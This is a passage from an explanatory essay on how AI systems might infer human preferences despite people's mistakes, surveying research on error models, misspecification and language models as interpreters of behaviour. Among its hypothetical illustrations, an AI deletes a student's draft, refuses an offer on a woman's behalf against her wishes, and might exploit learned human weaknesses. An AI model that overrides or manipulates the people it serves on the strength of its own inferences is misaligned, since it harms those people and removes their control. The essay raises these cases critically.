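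Programs can also learn the habits of one player. According to *Matilda* (2026), adjusting Maia to an individual improved its predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points but took at least 5,000 of that person's games. A newer method, described in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), needs only about 20.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens inside Maia-2 when it predicts a blunder. They collected over a million positions in which it predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the program's internal activity. The classifiers were correct about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. When they retrained only the program's last layer, the program found the best move in 82.8% of these positions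 at the lowest ratings, up from 14.4%.

Maia-2 can thus represent a threat on the board and still predict that a weak player will overlook it. The AI in the original cancer inference failed to allow for such oversights. The experiment examines what the program represents, though, and a real beginner who blunders may never have noticed the threat. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia has no explicit model of the thinking behind people's moves.

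Even without such a model, Maia provides information that β lacks, because it estimates how hard a particular position is for players of a particular strength. Suppose a tournament organiser thinks there is a 1% chance that a player is losing on purpose, and that someone doing so would make a certain blunder half the time. If she makes that blunder and Maia predicts that 40% of honest players with her rating would too, the organiser's estimate should rise only to 1.2%. If Maia predicts 1%, it should rise to 34%.

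This works because Maia learned from a great many games, nearly all of which had the same known goal. An AI studying cancer research has only one history to learn from and no known goal.

### Excusing indifference

If an AI can always assume that people didn't think of an option, it can explain away any decision not to take it. For example, a town might be short of parking and have a large old cemetery in its centre. An AI thinks it equally likely that the residents would gain 10 points from paving the cemetery over or lose 10. If it assumes they have thought of doing this, their choice to leave the cemetery alone raises the probability that they would hate the change from 50% to more than 99.99%. If it assumes a one-in-a-million chance that they have thought of it, the probability stays at 50%, so the AI learns nothing from their restraint and might conclude that a car park is worth trying.

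The value of c that corrects the cancer calculation gives the wrong answer here. The AI therefore needs a separate estimate for each option, and it can't get one from people not choosing the option, because indifference would also explain that. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests, every agent wanted something on a list of 3 to 20 goals, so the observer never had to consider that an agent might want none of them.

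Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main impossibility proof relies on a similar ambiguity. A person who picks the same option every time might like only that option, or might like all the options equally. The reward functions for these two cases are a fixed distance apart, so any guess the observer makes will be at least half that distance from one of them.

The forgetful agents show how an observer could resolve this ambiguity. The agent with no memory skips the room and turns at random, as would someone who didn't care about the reward. But if the assistant tells both which way to turn, the forgetful one will follow the advice, while the indifferent one has no reason to. Jacob and colleagues likewise suggest giving a hint to the agent that can't find the orange star. A good hint helps a person without changing what she wants, as when Bob tells Alice about the allergy.

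Another check is to give people more time. If they make fewer blunders in slower games, at least some of their mistakes in fast ones came from a lack of thinking time. The observer could also measure ability on tasks where the goal is known, as a chess rating does. But skill at chess is weak evidence of skill at chemistry, and a player who has been losing on purpose will have a rating below her true ability, so her next deliberate loss will look like a real failure.

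A harder problem is that people tend to think more about things they care about. Jacob and colleagues expected chess players to plan for longer against stronger opponents, and the inferred budgets were higher in those games. A thinking budget can therefore reflect effort as well as ability. Suppose a husband forgets his wife's birthday. He may truly not have thought of it, but if husbands who care remember 95% of the time and the others remember 30% of the time, someone who was 90% sure that he cares should now be 39% sure.

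This also complicates the repaired calculation, which assumed that people were equally likely to think of the path to a cure whether or not they cared. In fact, people who want a cure are more likely to look for one. How much this changes the result depends on how often looking would have succeeded. If caring raised the chance of finding the path from one in a million to one in ten, the AI's belief that people care would fall only from 99% to 98.9%, but if caring raised the chance to 99%, the belief would fall to about 50%.

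The AI can partly judge this by how hard people have tried. Researchers have spent decades running trials and testing compounds, so the lack of a general cure suggests that one is very hard to find. In the town, any councillor could have thought of paving over the cemetery and worked out the cost in an afternoon. If nobody has asked for an estimate, the AI should suspect they don't want the car park.

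## Learning the pattern of mistakes from data

The models of temptation, forgetting and short-sighted planning cover only mistakes that a researcher thought to write down. People surely make others, so it would help if a machine could learn the error model from their behaviour.

An AI can't learn the pattern of people's mistakes from their behaviour alone, because any reward function can fit that behaviour if there are no limits on the planner. The AI needs some assumption to start from. How weak can this assumption be, and how much harm does a slightly wrong error model do?

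### A planner learned from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two assumptions. The first is that the observer knows what people want in some tasks, such as to win at chess, and can study their mistakes there. The second is that people are close to optimal, which rules out the explanation that they want the opposite of what they get. Both approaches also assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a very strong requirement, since people may have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task.

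Their planner is a neural network. Given a map and a reward function, it produces the probability of each move from each square. When the observer knows some of the goals, it learns in two steps:

1. It trains the network on tasks with known rewards until the network's moves match the person's. The network then plans, and errs, roughly as she does.
2. On tasks with unknown rewards, it leaves the network alone and adjusts a guess at the rewards until the network's moves match hers again.

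When the observer knows none of the goals, it first trains the network to copy a perfect planner on invented maps, then uses the network to roughly guess the rewards. Next, it adjusts the network and the guessed rewards together to fit the person's moves. The near-optimal assumption affects the result only through the first step.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people whose true rewards they had set. The people moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were naive or sophisticated discounters, saw only nearby rewards, or misjudged how reliably their moves would work. They tested each type with and without random slips. For comparison, they also tested two methods that used the same kind of network but assumed either perfect planning or noisy rationality.

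The table shows how much reward each observer would earn for the person if it planned perfectly using the rewards it inferred, as a percentage of the best possible reward.

| Simulated person | Assumes perfect planning | Assumes noisy rationality | Learns from known goals | Learns from a near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
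| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Noisily rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive discounter with slips | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident with slips | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption. The observer that assumed perfect planning did well when people planned perfectly, but sometimes earned almost no reward when they made mistakes. The learning methods worked reasonably well in both cases, although they didn't score highest in every comparison. The score is also a lenient measure, because an observer can earn most of the reward by finding the best square and staying there, even if it is wrong about the others.

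When Shah and colleagues replaced the neural network with an exact planning calculation, the score for a perfect planner rose to 98.1%, about 10 points above the learned planners. They concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their results look more mixed, because the exact calculation scored only 8.7% when the person was noisily rational. It helped only when its assumption about the person was roughly right. Shah and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as networks get better at planning.

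Without the near-optimal start, the network and the rewards together fitted a perfect planner's behaviour better than any other version did, predicting 72% of moves on new maps, compared with 64% with the start. But planning with the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The most accurate predictor had therefore learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

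Neither assumption transfers easily to cancer research. An AI could learn from chess and puzzles how far ahead people look, but it would have to assume that chemists search for compounds as chess players search for moves. The assumption that people act close to optimally is more dangerous, because if the AI judges "close to optimal" by its own knowledge, it again assumes that people who wanted a cure would have come close to finding one.

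### When the other options change the choice

Shah and colleagues recommend an approach between writing an error model by hand and learning it entirely from data. One such approach starts from a psychological theory and uses data to fill in the details.

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, did this for choices that depend on what else is on offer. In their hypothetical example, 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% prefer a trip to London, with free coffee on both. A travel agent then adds the same London trip without the coffee. This third option is plainly worse than the original London trip, yet the share choosing London with coffee may rise to 40%. Psychologists call such a shift a *context effect*.

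Noisy rationality can't explain this effect. The formula keeps the ratio between the first two trips at 70 to 30 whatever else is available, so an extra option can only take customers from both. An observer using the formula would conclude that the third trip had made people like London more.

The theory that De Peuter and colleagues adopted explains the shift without any change in what people want. It assumes that people have only a rough idea of each option's value, but can also compare options one feature at a time. They may struggle to choose between Paris and London, but they can easily see that free coffee is better than no coffee. That comparison is some evidence that the London trip with coffee is good, so a sensible person who is unsure of its value will lean towards it.

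To infer preferences with this theory, an observer has to average over everything the person might have perceived, and calculating that average exactly is too slow. De Peuter and colleagues trained one network to estimate the values a person would arrive at from a given set of blurred perceptions, and another to predict the person's choice. They also made a combined version that can learn from data how one feature changes the weight people give to another.

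The combined version reduced the usual measure of prediction error by 4% to 6% compared with noisy rationality on real people's choices between hotels, voting districts and rental properties. An older statistical model did best on a fourth set of choices, about cars.

These are small improvements, but the effect on the inferred values was much larger. In the study of voting districts, participants said which of two districts looked more compact, and small groups separately ranked whole sets of districts. The observer had to work out people's standard of compactness from the paired choices and then produce the rankings:

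| Model | Prediction error on paired choices (lower is better) | Pairs in the same order as the separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | 3,432 | 58% |
| Older statistical model of context effects | 3,305 | 64% |
| Psychological theory alone | 3,371 | 81% |
| Combined version | 3,276 | 76% |

The percentages are converted from De Peuter and colleagues' rank correlations, and guessing would score 50%. The older statistical model predicted the paired choices better than the psychological theory alone but was much worse at recovering people's standard. A developer choosing between them by predictive accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one.

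The test used only six sets of districts, and compactness is a judgement about shapes, so the result may not carry over to what people want. De Peuter and colleagues also had to restrict the models' settings to get sensible values, using what they already knew about plausible ones. But they could compare the inferred values with something other than the original choices, which most studies in this field cannot do.

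A second example of the middle ground concerns who should receive a donated kidney. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) used two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, in which people chose which of two patients should get the kidney. Their method assumes that a person first simplifies each fact about the patients and then adds up the results. It learns a separate set of simplifications for each person.

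For one participant, the method found that whether a patient had dependants mattered a lot, but how many mattered little. The years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants, and past crimes hardly mattered. The method predicted this participant's choices 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a standard model that gives each fact a fixed weight. Across all participants, the method's accuracy was 90% in both studies, and the standard model's was 90% in one and 89% in the other. The method's advantage is that it shows how a person decides in a form that the person could check.

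Someone still has to decide whether a simplification is a mistake. A participant who treats patients with one dependant and patients with four alike may be saving effort, and might be glad if an AI counted the dependants properly. Or she may believe that a patient's claim to a kidney shouldn't grow with the size of the family. As with Victor's donations, we can't tell which from her choices alone.

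Cousins and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own model, asking whether an AI built this way would follow the process people use or an idealised version of it. The model assumes, for example, that the order in which people see two patients makes no difference, but people sometimes violate such rules.

### Lowering β for suspect answers

Language model developers need an error model that works for thousands of people answering all kinds of questions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noisy-rationality formula but gives each comparison its own β.

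A famous puzzle illustrates the problem. Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people pick the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A developer who trains a model on these judgements with a fixed β will teach it the same mistake.

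In the new method, a second language model reads the question and the answers and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias. A formula turns this into β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. β is close to 1 when D is well below θ, so the comparison counts almost in full, and close to zero when D is well above θ, so it counts for very little.

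Suppose three people choose the biased answer to the Linda puzzle and one chooses the correct answer. With β fixed at 1, training gives the biased answer a reward 1.1 points higher than the correct one. Lowering β equally for everyone would still leave the biased answer with the higher reward. But if β is 0.1 for the three biased choices and 0.9 for the correct one, the correct answer gets a reward about 1.7 points higher.

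Horter and colleagues decide whether to suspect a mistake based on the answer a person chose, not on the question. Some earlier methods lowered β for every answer to a difficult question. This discounts the answer of someone with statistical training who avoids the trap, even though hers is among the most useful in the data.

They tested the method on two collections of questions designed to provoke biased answers. For each question, they took one correct and one biased answer, and simulated human choices by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger collection, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training with a fixed β cut this to 1.8%, while training with an adjustable β raised it to 67.6%. Several other fixed values did no better, and neither did choosing β at random. Even when biased choices outnumbered correct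 ones five to one, the adjustable version reached 53.5%.

The improvement depends on the second model recognising the bias. That model was more than 85% accurate on 21 kinds of bias, and for each of these the correct-answer rate rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues think a less accurate second model might still help, since strong models trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model, but their results show little sign of this. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the second model where its answers were consistently reversed, so people still supplied some of the knowledge of what counts as a mistake.

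The simulated choices are a bigger limitation. Real people don't make the textbook mistake exactly three times in four, and their mistakes don't come with a correct answer. Logic gives the correct answer to the Linda puzzle, but not to most questions about what people want. Suppose a patient turns down a gruelling treatment that would probably give her two more years of life. A judge that classified her refusal as impatience would lower β until the refusal counted for almost nothing, even if she had thought about it for months.

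Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. This rule is reasonable for known biases, but it limits the method to mistakes psychologists have already catalogued.

Using a separate β for each choice could help an AI avoid the cancer inference, much as using one for each kind of task would. But the judge would need to know how hard the discovery was for people, and no list of biases includes that information.

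### How a missing factor turns into a preference

Every error model in use leaves something out. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that the three most common models of how preferences lead to behaviour are all far simpler than the way people actually behave. *Misspecification* means that people's true behaviour is not among the possibilities a method allows. More data doesn't fix this, because every explanation available to the method is wrong.

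In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt argues that machine learning is good at predicting observable things but less useful for inferring hidden ones. Preferences are always hidden. If a model leaves out a cause of someone's behaviour, it will attribute that cause's effect to something it does include, often the reward function, which is usually the most flexible part of the model.

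Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in a follow-up post on inverse reinforcement learning, describe someone who has nine days to write a paper, puts it off until the last day, and finishes it then. An unbiased person would write the paper on the first day if it was worth the trouble, and otherwise would never write it.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain the delay even if she cares a great deal. Suppose writing is worth −1 point to her on the day she does it, and the finished paper brings 20 points ten days later. With the same discounting formula, writing today is worth −1 + 20/11 = 0.8 points to her, while writing tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 20/12 = 1.2 points. If she doesn't foresee that she will think the same tomorrow, she puts it off again. On the last day, the alternative is no paper, so she writes it.

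Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with two models. The first allowed only for random noise. After six days of delay, it gave a very high probability that finishing the paper was worth less to her than avoiding the work. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had begun, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second model also allowed for discounting, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

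Adding the wrong bias to the model can also do harm. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, which is a common mistake. An AI that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing at night. It could then delete her draft so that she could enjoy starting again.

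The answer can even depend on when the observer is watching. The person who changed her mind about waiting a day for 10 extra dollars looks very impatient in one choice and patient in the other. An observer that assumes exponential discounting will reach different conclusions about her depending on which kind of choice is more common in its data.

Long plans make the problem worse. In another of Steinhardt and Evans' examples, somebody spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she likes boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her actual goal could be right every day, but if it is wrong on two days for some other reason, it will score lower than the first model. If a short cut to her goal then appears, the first model will predict that she ignores it and carries on with the task.

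A good model of her goal might also predict details, such as which parts of the task she takes most care over, and so eventually make the best predictions. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they describe a similar hope that failed. Because linguists describe sentences as branching trees, researchers expected language models built on trees to predict words best. Models that treated language as a simple sequence did better, apparently because tree structure rarely matters for prediction. Goals may likewise matter in only a small share of everyday behaviour.

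Misspecification can enter before the AI starts to infer preferences. Suppose an AI learns from a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. The AI has to decide whether the blow was an action that shows what the pilot wanted or an involuntary movement. If it uses ready-made software to label the actions in the video, it adopts whatever answer is built into that software, and its later calculations can't correct it.

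Rohin Shah, introducing Steinhardt's post, suggests that a hand-written model of human biases would be incomplete but would still do better than assuming people are perfect, and that developers could improve it as they noticed its failures. This is probably right as long as they can notice them. The student would see that her draft was gone, but developers may see no sign of failure when an AI never looks for a cure because it thinks nobody wants one.

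### Which errors are harmless

Every error model is wrong somewhere, so it matters which errors change the conclusion. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes a mathematical framework for deciding this, which sorts reward functions into classes whose members are interchangeable for the observer's purpose. An error in the model of behaviour is harmless if the observer still ends up in the right class. The paper it summarises, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), uses the framework to derive necessary and sufficient conditions for each of the standard models, which specify exactly which errors are harmless.

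The boundary depends on what the observer wants to know. Suppose Ana now has three roads to work, and she takes the coast road on 60% of mornings, the motorway on 30% and a back lane on 10%. An observer that assumes noisy rationality with β at 1 will conclude that the coast road is worth 0.7 points more to her than the motorway and 1.8 points more than the back lane. Now consider some ways in which it could be wrong about her:

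- If her true β is 0.5, all the real differences are twice as large. The order of the roads is still right, so the observer will recommend the right one.
- If she takes the back lane only when she misses a turning, her choices say nothing about how much she likes it. The observer may misjudge it badly, but it will still recommend the coast road correctly, unless she would in fact like the back lane best.
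- If she takes the coast road out of habit and would prefer the motorway, the observer will recommend the wrong road.

For a single choice like this, an observer that assumes noisy rationality will always infer that a person likes best whatever she chooses most often. It is therefore right about her favourite whenever she chooses it most often, however strange the pattern of her other choices. To learn how strongly she prefers it, the observer needs a much more accurate model.

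This rule explains why noisy rationality works for commuters but fails for curing cancer. Most people take their favourite road on most days. But if people want a cure above almost anything else, they have never taken the series of actions they would value most, because those actions would lead to the cure.

Errors about how people treat the future can do more harm than errors about β. Suppose a woman could give up 10 points now to take a training course that would earn her a qualification worth 15 points next year. She values next year's rewards at half their size, so the qualification is worth only 7.5 points to her today, and she turns the course down. An observer that assumes she doesn't discount future rewards will conclude that the qualification is worth less than 10 points to her. If somebody then offers her the same qualification immediately for 12 points, she should accept, but the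 observer will advise her to refuse, or even refuse on her behalf if it trusts its estimate more than her answer.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that one can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. These biases are designed to do the most harm, and ordinary human biases may be less damaging. They also identified assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They checked these conclusions on control tasks with simulated and human data. Under those assumptions, improving the human model is worthwhile because it lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be.

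The noisy-rationality formula shows how both results can hold. If someone chooses one option over another with probability p, the observer infers that the difference in value is ln(p / (1 − p)) / β. With β at 1:

| How often she chooses the better option | Inferred difference in value |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 0.04 |
| 95% | 2.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 99.999% | 11.5 |

Near the top of the table, an error of one percentage point in the frequency has little effect. For frequencies between 5% and 95%, it changes the inferred difference by at most about 0.2 points. But between the last two rows, an increase of a tenth of a percentage point adds 4.6 points, and the inferred difference grows without limit as the frequency approaches 100%.

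Suppose a woman presses the wrong button once in a thousand times because her finger slips, whatever is at stake. When the choice matters a lot to her, she will pick the better option about 99.9% of the time. An observer that doesn't know about the slips will estimate that she values the better option 6.9 points more, whether the true difference is 10 points or 10,000. An error of one part in a thousand in the model of her behaviour can therefore cause an error of almost any size in the inferred reward.

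The cancer inference also lies at this end of the scale, because people carry on without a cure every time. In the repaired calculation, lowering the assumed chance that people think of the path by one percentage point reversed the AI's conclusion. An AI that learned its error model from data would have to estimate such chances accurately for events it had never seen, such as a chemist thinking of a compound that nobody has thought of before.

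### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can reveal more about her preferences than a rational one if the observer models her irrationality correctly.

In one example, a person near a hole could go for either of two rewards. The risk of falling is too great to justify either, so a rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth to her, and an observer learns nothing about which she prefers. An optimistic person underestimates the danger and goes for the reward she values more, which shows the observer her preference.

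Suppose, using invented figures, that an optimist heads for her preferred reward of two 95% of the time, and that an observer initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer either. If the observer knows she is an optimist, watching one attempt makes it 95% sure which reward she prefers. If she were rational and stayed away from both, the observer would still be at even odds after watching her a thousand times.

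The diner's detour to avoid the donut shop was informative for a similar reason. If she had felt no temptation, she would have taken the shortest route to the café, and an observer would have learned nothing about how she feels about donuts.

The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. An observer that thinks the optimist understands the danger would have to suppose that she values the reward enormously or doesn't mind falling into the hole. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly treating a person with systematic biases as noisily rational does more damage than the biases themselves. Their results support work on better error models but don't show that anyone has a good enough one for real people, whose mistakes come from many causes at once.

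Armstrong raises a different objection, which is that a system that learns how people go wrong also learns how to exploit them.

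## What people say and what language models know about them

An AI may not need a better model of human error to see that people want a cure for cancer, because people say so in fundraising appeals, in parliaments and at funerals. An AI that had read even a little of this would have good reason to think they care about finding one.

Speech is strong evidence of what people want because it largely avoids the ability gap. A chemist can easily say what she hopes her research will achieve, even though she can't make a compound she has never thought of. People can also talk about outcomes that nobody has ever been able to choose.

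Suppose an AI has made the cancer inference and puts the probability that people care at 0.9%. It then surveys ten people, and all ten say they want a cure. If people would say this 95% of the time when they care and 30% of the time when they don't, the ten answers raise the probability to 99.9%. But admitting that you don't care about cancer is embarrassing. If people who don't care would still say they want a cure 90% of the time, the same answers raise the probability only to 1.5%.

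The AI therefore has to know how often indifferent people claim to care, and it can't learn this from their answers. Those answers, like Victor's remarks about himself, are behaviour that needs an error model. Someone in the town with the old cemetery may speak against the car park at a public meeting because her neighbours have. Other people are sincere but wrong about themselves, like a man who says for years that he wants to run his department and is miserable once he does.

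Horter and colleagues mention several biases that make the preferences people express differ from those they would hold on reflection. One is scope insensitivity, which means giving too little weight to how much is at stake. Suppose a woman says she would give 20 dollars to research that would save 100 patients, and the same amount to research that would save 10,000. An AI that took both answers literally would infer that she places no value on saving the other 9,900 patients. Although her answers are good evidence that she wants patients to live, they don't reliably show how much she wants it.

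People also leave out much of what they want. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes someone who asks an AI to pay a bill but wants the payment scheduled for a later date and charged to her credit card. She may think this too obvious to mention, while the AI has access only to her checking account. If the AI knew how she expected it to carry out the task, it could narrow down her goal, because everything she wants must be true at the end of the plan she has in mind.

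### How people explain one another

People interpret each other's failures and evasions all the time without writing down an error model. When a friend misses a party, people ask whether he couldn't come or didn't want to, and they look for evidence such as a cancelled train. The proposal is to have an AI borrow this practice, which already includes the distinction between being unable and being unwilling that the cancer inference lacks.

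In 2016, the psychologists Jara-Ettinger, Gweon, Schulz and Tenenbaum set out a theory of how this works, called the *naive utility calculus*. It holds that people expect one another to act when the reward is greater than the cost. When someone doesn't act, an observer can infer only that the reward was less than the cost for her. A tall child who leaves a biscuit on a high shelf probably doesn't want it much, because she could reach it easily. If a short child leaves it there, the observer learns very little about how much she wants it, because it would be hard for her to reach.

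C is enormous for a cure that nobody knows how to find, so people can want a cure very badly and still not have one. The AI in the cancer inference mistakenly uses its own C.

Even young children consider competence when they judge how nice someone is. In experiments that Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz published in 2015, children saw two characters refuse to help. The children inferred that the less competent one was nicer, although they still preferred the more competent one. People judge the two law students who fail the same exam in the same way.

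Armstrong, who had helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, argued for borrowing this practice in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. He calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people already make the assumptions an AI needs, and mostly make the same ones. An AI that had learned these assumptions could use them to interpret anyone, whereas learning one person's preferences would be little help in working out another's. Armstrong also argues that these assumptions are part of what defines human values.

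Some readers of his post objected that this only moves the difficulty, because an AI has to interpret people's behaviour to learn how they explain each other, and that is no easier than interpreting the behaviour they are explaining. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier, but he didn't think it was insoluble. He suggested that an observer might be able to use neuroscience to find the mental models in which people label some outcomes as better than others, though he admitted that this was close to science fiction for now.

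A harder objection to answer is that people misjudge each other, so an AI that learned their judgements would also have to learn when to distrust them. If most people wrongly think that a quiet colleague is unambitious, an AI that copied their judgements would make the same mistake. One commenter would reject any AI that inferred someone's values solely from the commenter's current picture of that person and acted on them, because the picture might rest on bad information or muddled philosophy.

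### Inferring values from other values

People can also tell what someone wants without having seen them make a similar choice. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from the facts that almost everyone wants to stay healthy and that scorpions can hurt people, without having met the cousin or relied on any record of him running away from scorpions.

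The general idea is that people want many things as a means to other things, so an AI can work out some of their values from others. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Assuming that she doesn't value the injection for itself, its value to her comes from the difference she thinks it makes to her chance of catching flu:

value of the vaccine = (chance of flu without it − chance of flu with it) × how bad flu is

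Suppose a woman values getting flu at −10 points and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Getting vaccinated is then worth 1.5 points to her. An observer who sees her get the vaccine can also reason in the other direction and infer that she wants to avoid flu.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could miss this. It might infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, which would predict her visit to the clinic but not whether she would like a cure for flu. De Font-Reaulx blames the usual way of representing preferences. A utility function can record that she values one outcome more than another, but not that she values the first because it leads to the second.

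This gives an AI a way to avoid the cancer inference. Nobody has chosen a general cure, but patients endure chemotherapy to live longer, and their families travel a long way to spend time with them. If the AI infers from this that people want to live and to keep their relatives alive, it can infer that they would value a cure, even if they haven't found one. It helps that the AI understands better than people do what a cure would achieve. De Font-Reaulx makes a similar point about unprecedented catastrophes, which nobody has had the chance to avoid but which would destroy much that people are known to care about.

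The method relies on the AI having found all the relevant basic values. Suppose it has learned that the people in the town want easier parking and shorter walks, but not that they value the graves of their families. It would then infer that they want the cemetery paved over. A missing value could therefore do as much harm as a missing bias did in the error models.

The result also depends on whose beliefs go into the calculation. De Font-Reaulx leaves open the case of a man who values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. The AI would infer that he wants cigarettes if it used his beliefs, but not if it used its own, and choosing between them requires a normative assumption. The choice makes little difference for the cure, because people and the AI agree that it would save lives.

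### Language models as interpreters

Armstrong has since proposed that language models could supply the normative assumptions. These models are trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people explaining one another's behaviour, in novels, court judgments and letters to advice columns. A developer could describe someone's behaviour to a language model and ask what the person wants, how to check the answer and what further information would help.

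People find it hard to describe goals, so the explanations in the training text are often incomplete or wrong. People are better at describing what somebody did. A developer could therefore give the model a possible goal and ask what someone with that goal would do. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal from the person's actual behaviour, as it did for Ana's drive to work.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) takes this approach. The language model generates possible preferences and reasons about which actions each would make likely, and inverse planning uses this to infer what the person prefers. In one experiment, the person walks towards one of several restaurants, some of which may be closed, and the results can be compared with an exact Bayesian calculation.

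This would make the assumption behind the cancer inference easy to find. A developer could ask the model how likely a chemist seeking a cure would be to make one particular compound out of the millions she might try. If it answered "nearly certain", the developer would see the mistake before the AI acted on it.

Language models are less reliable when the answer has to be a number. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied systems that use a language model to estimate, from a person's stated preferences, how much she would pay for something. Suppose the model estimates that she would pay 200 dollars for one hotel room and 150 for another. It should then estimate that she would pay 50 dollars to swap the second for the first. If its estimate is 80, no single reward function fits all three answers. In tests with flights, apartments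 and hotels, they found large and persistent inconsistencies across six models. A developer who fits a reward function to such answers has to decide which of them are mistakes, much as someone inferring preferences from human behaviour does.

### Do language models expect people to make mistakes?

A language model could know a great deal about people and still expect them to choose better than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested this with 9,831 choices that people had already made between gambles. A typical problem offers 5 dollars for certain or a 50% chance of 10 dollars. Liu and colleagues asked five models from 2024 to predict the choices, and compared the predictions with what people actually chose and with the gamble that pays most on average.

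The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering:

| | With the gamble that pays most on average | With people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

All five models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did. The models at the bottom of the table came much closer to the rational answer than Llama-3-70B did, but they were hardly any better at predicting people's choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

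Leaving out the step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. Without it, GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with people's choices was 0.60, and its answers suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

In a second experiment, the language models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged which ones showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. For example, someone who takes that sweet when she could have had two others probably likes it more than someone who had no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking from an earlier study. People's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the best models that assume noisy rationality. When the options were electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87.

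This is encouraging for Armstrong's proposal, since GPT-4o had apparently learned how people interpret each other's choices, but it had also learned their mistakes. Earlier psychological research had found that people expect others to be more rational than they are, so an AI that relies on people's everyday explanations of behaviour will also pick up this expectation. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to match how people behave and another to match how they expect others to behave. An AI that infers preferences needs both kinds of knowledge, because it has to predict mistakes and recognise them as mistakes.

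The results don't show that a language model would make the cancer inference. Everyone in these experiments could see all the options, so there was no ability gap. A model can predict that people will choose well between two gambles and still account for the fact that a chemist doesn't know the cure. The danger is greater when, for example, a patient chooses between two treatments after a doctor tells her the odds. If she misunderstands them, a model that assumes she is rational will treat her mistake as a preference.

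Newer models do better, but progress has been slow. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, ran 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 through 258 psychology experiments on common sense, including moral judgement and reasoning about other people's minds. They scored how closely each model's average answers followed people's, with 1 as a perfect fit:

| Type of experiment | Best model | One half of the participants against the other |
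|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
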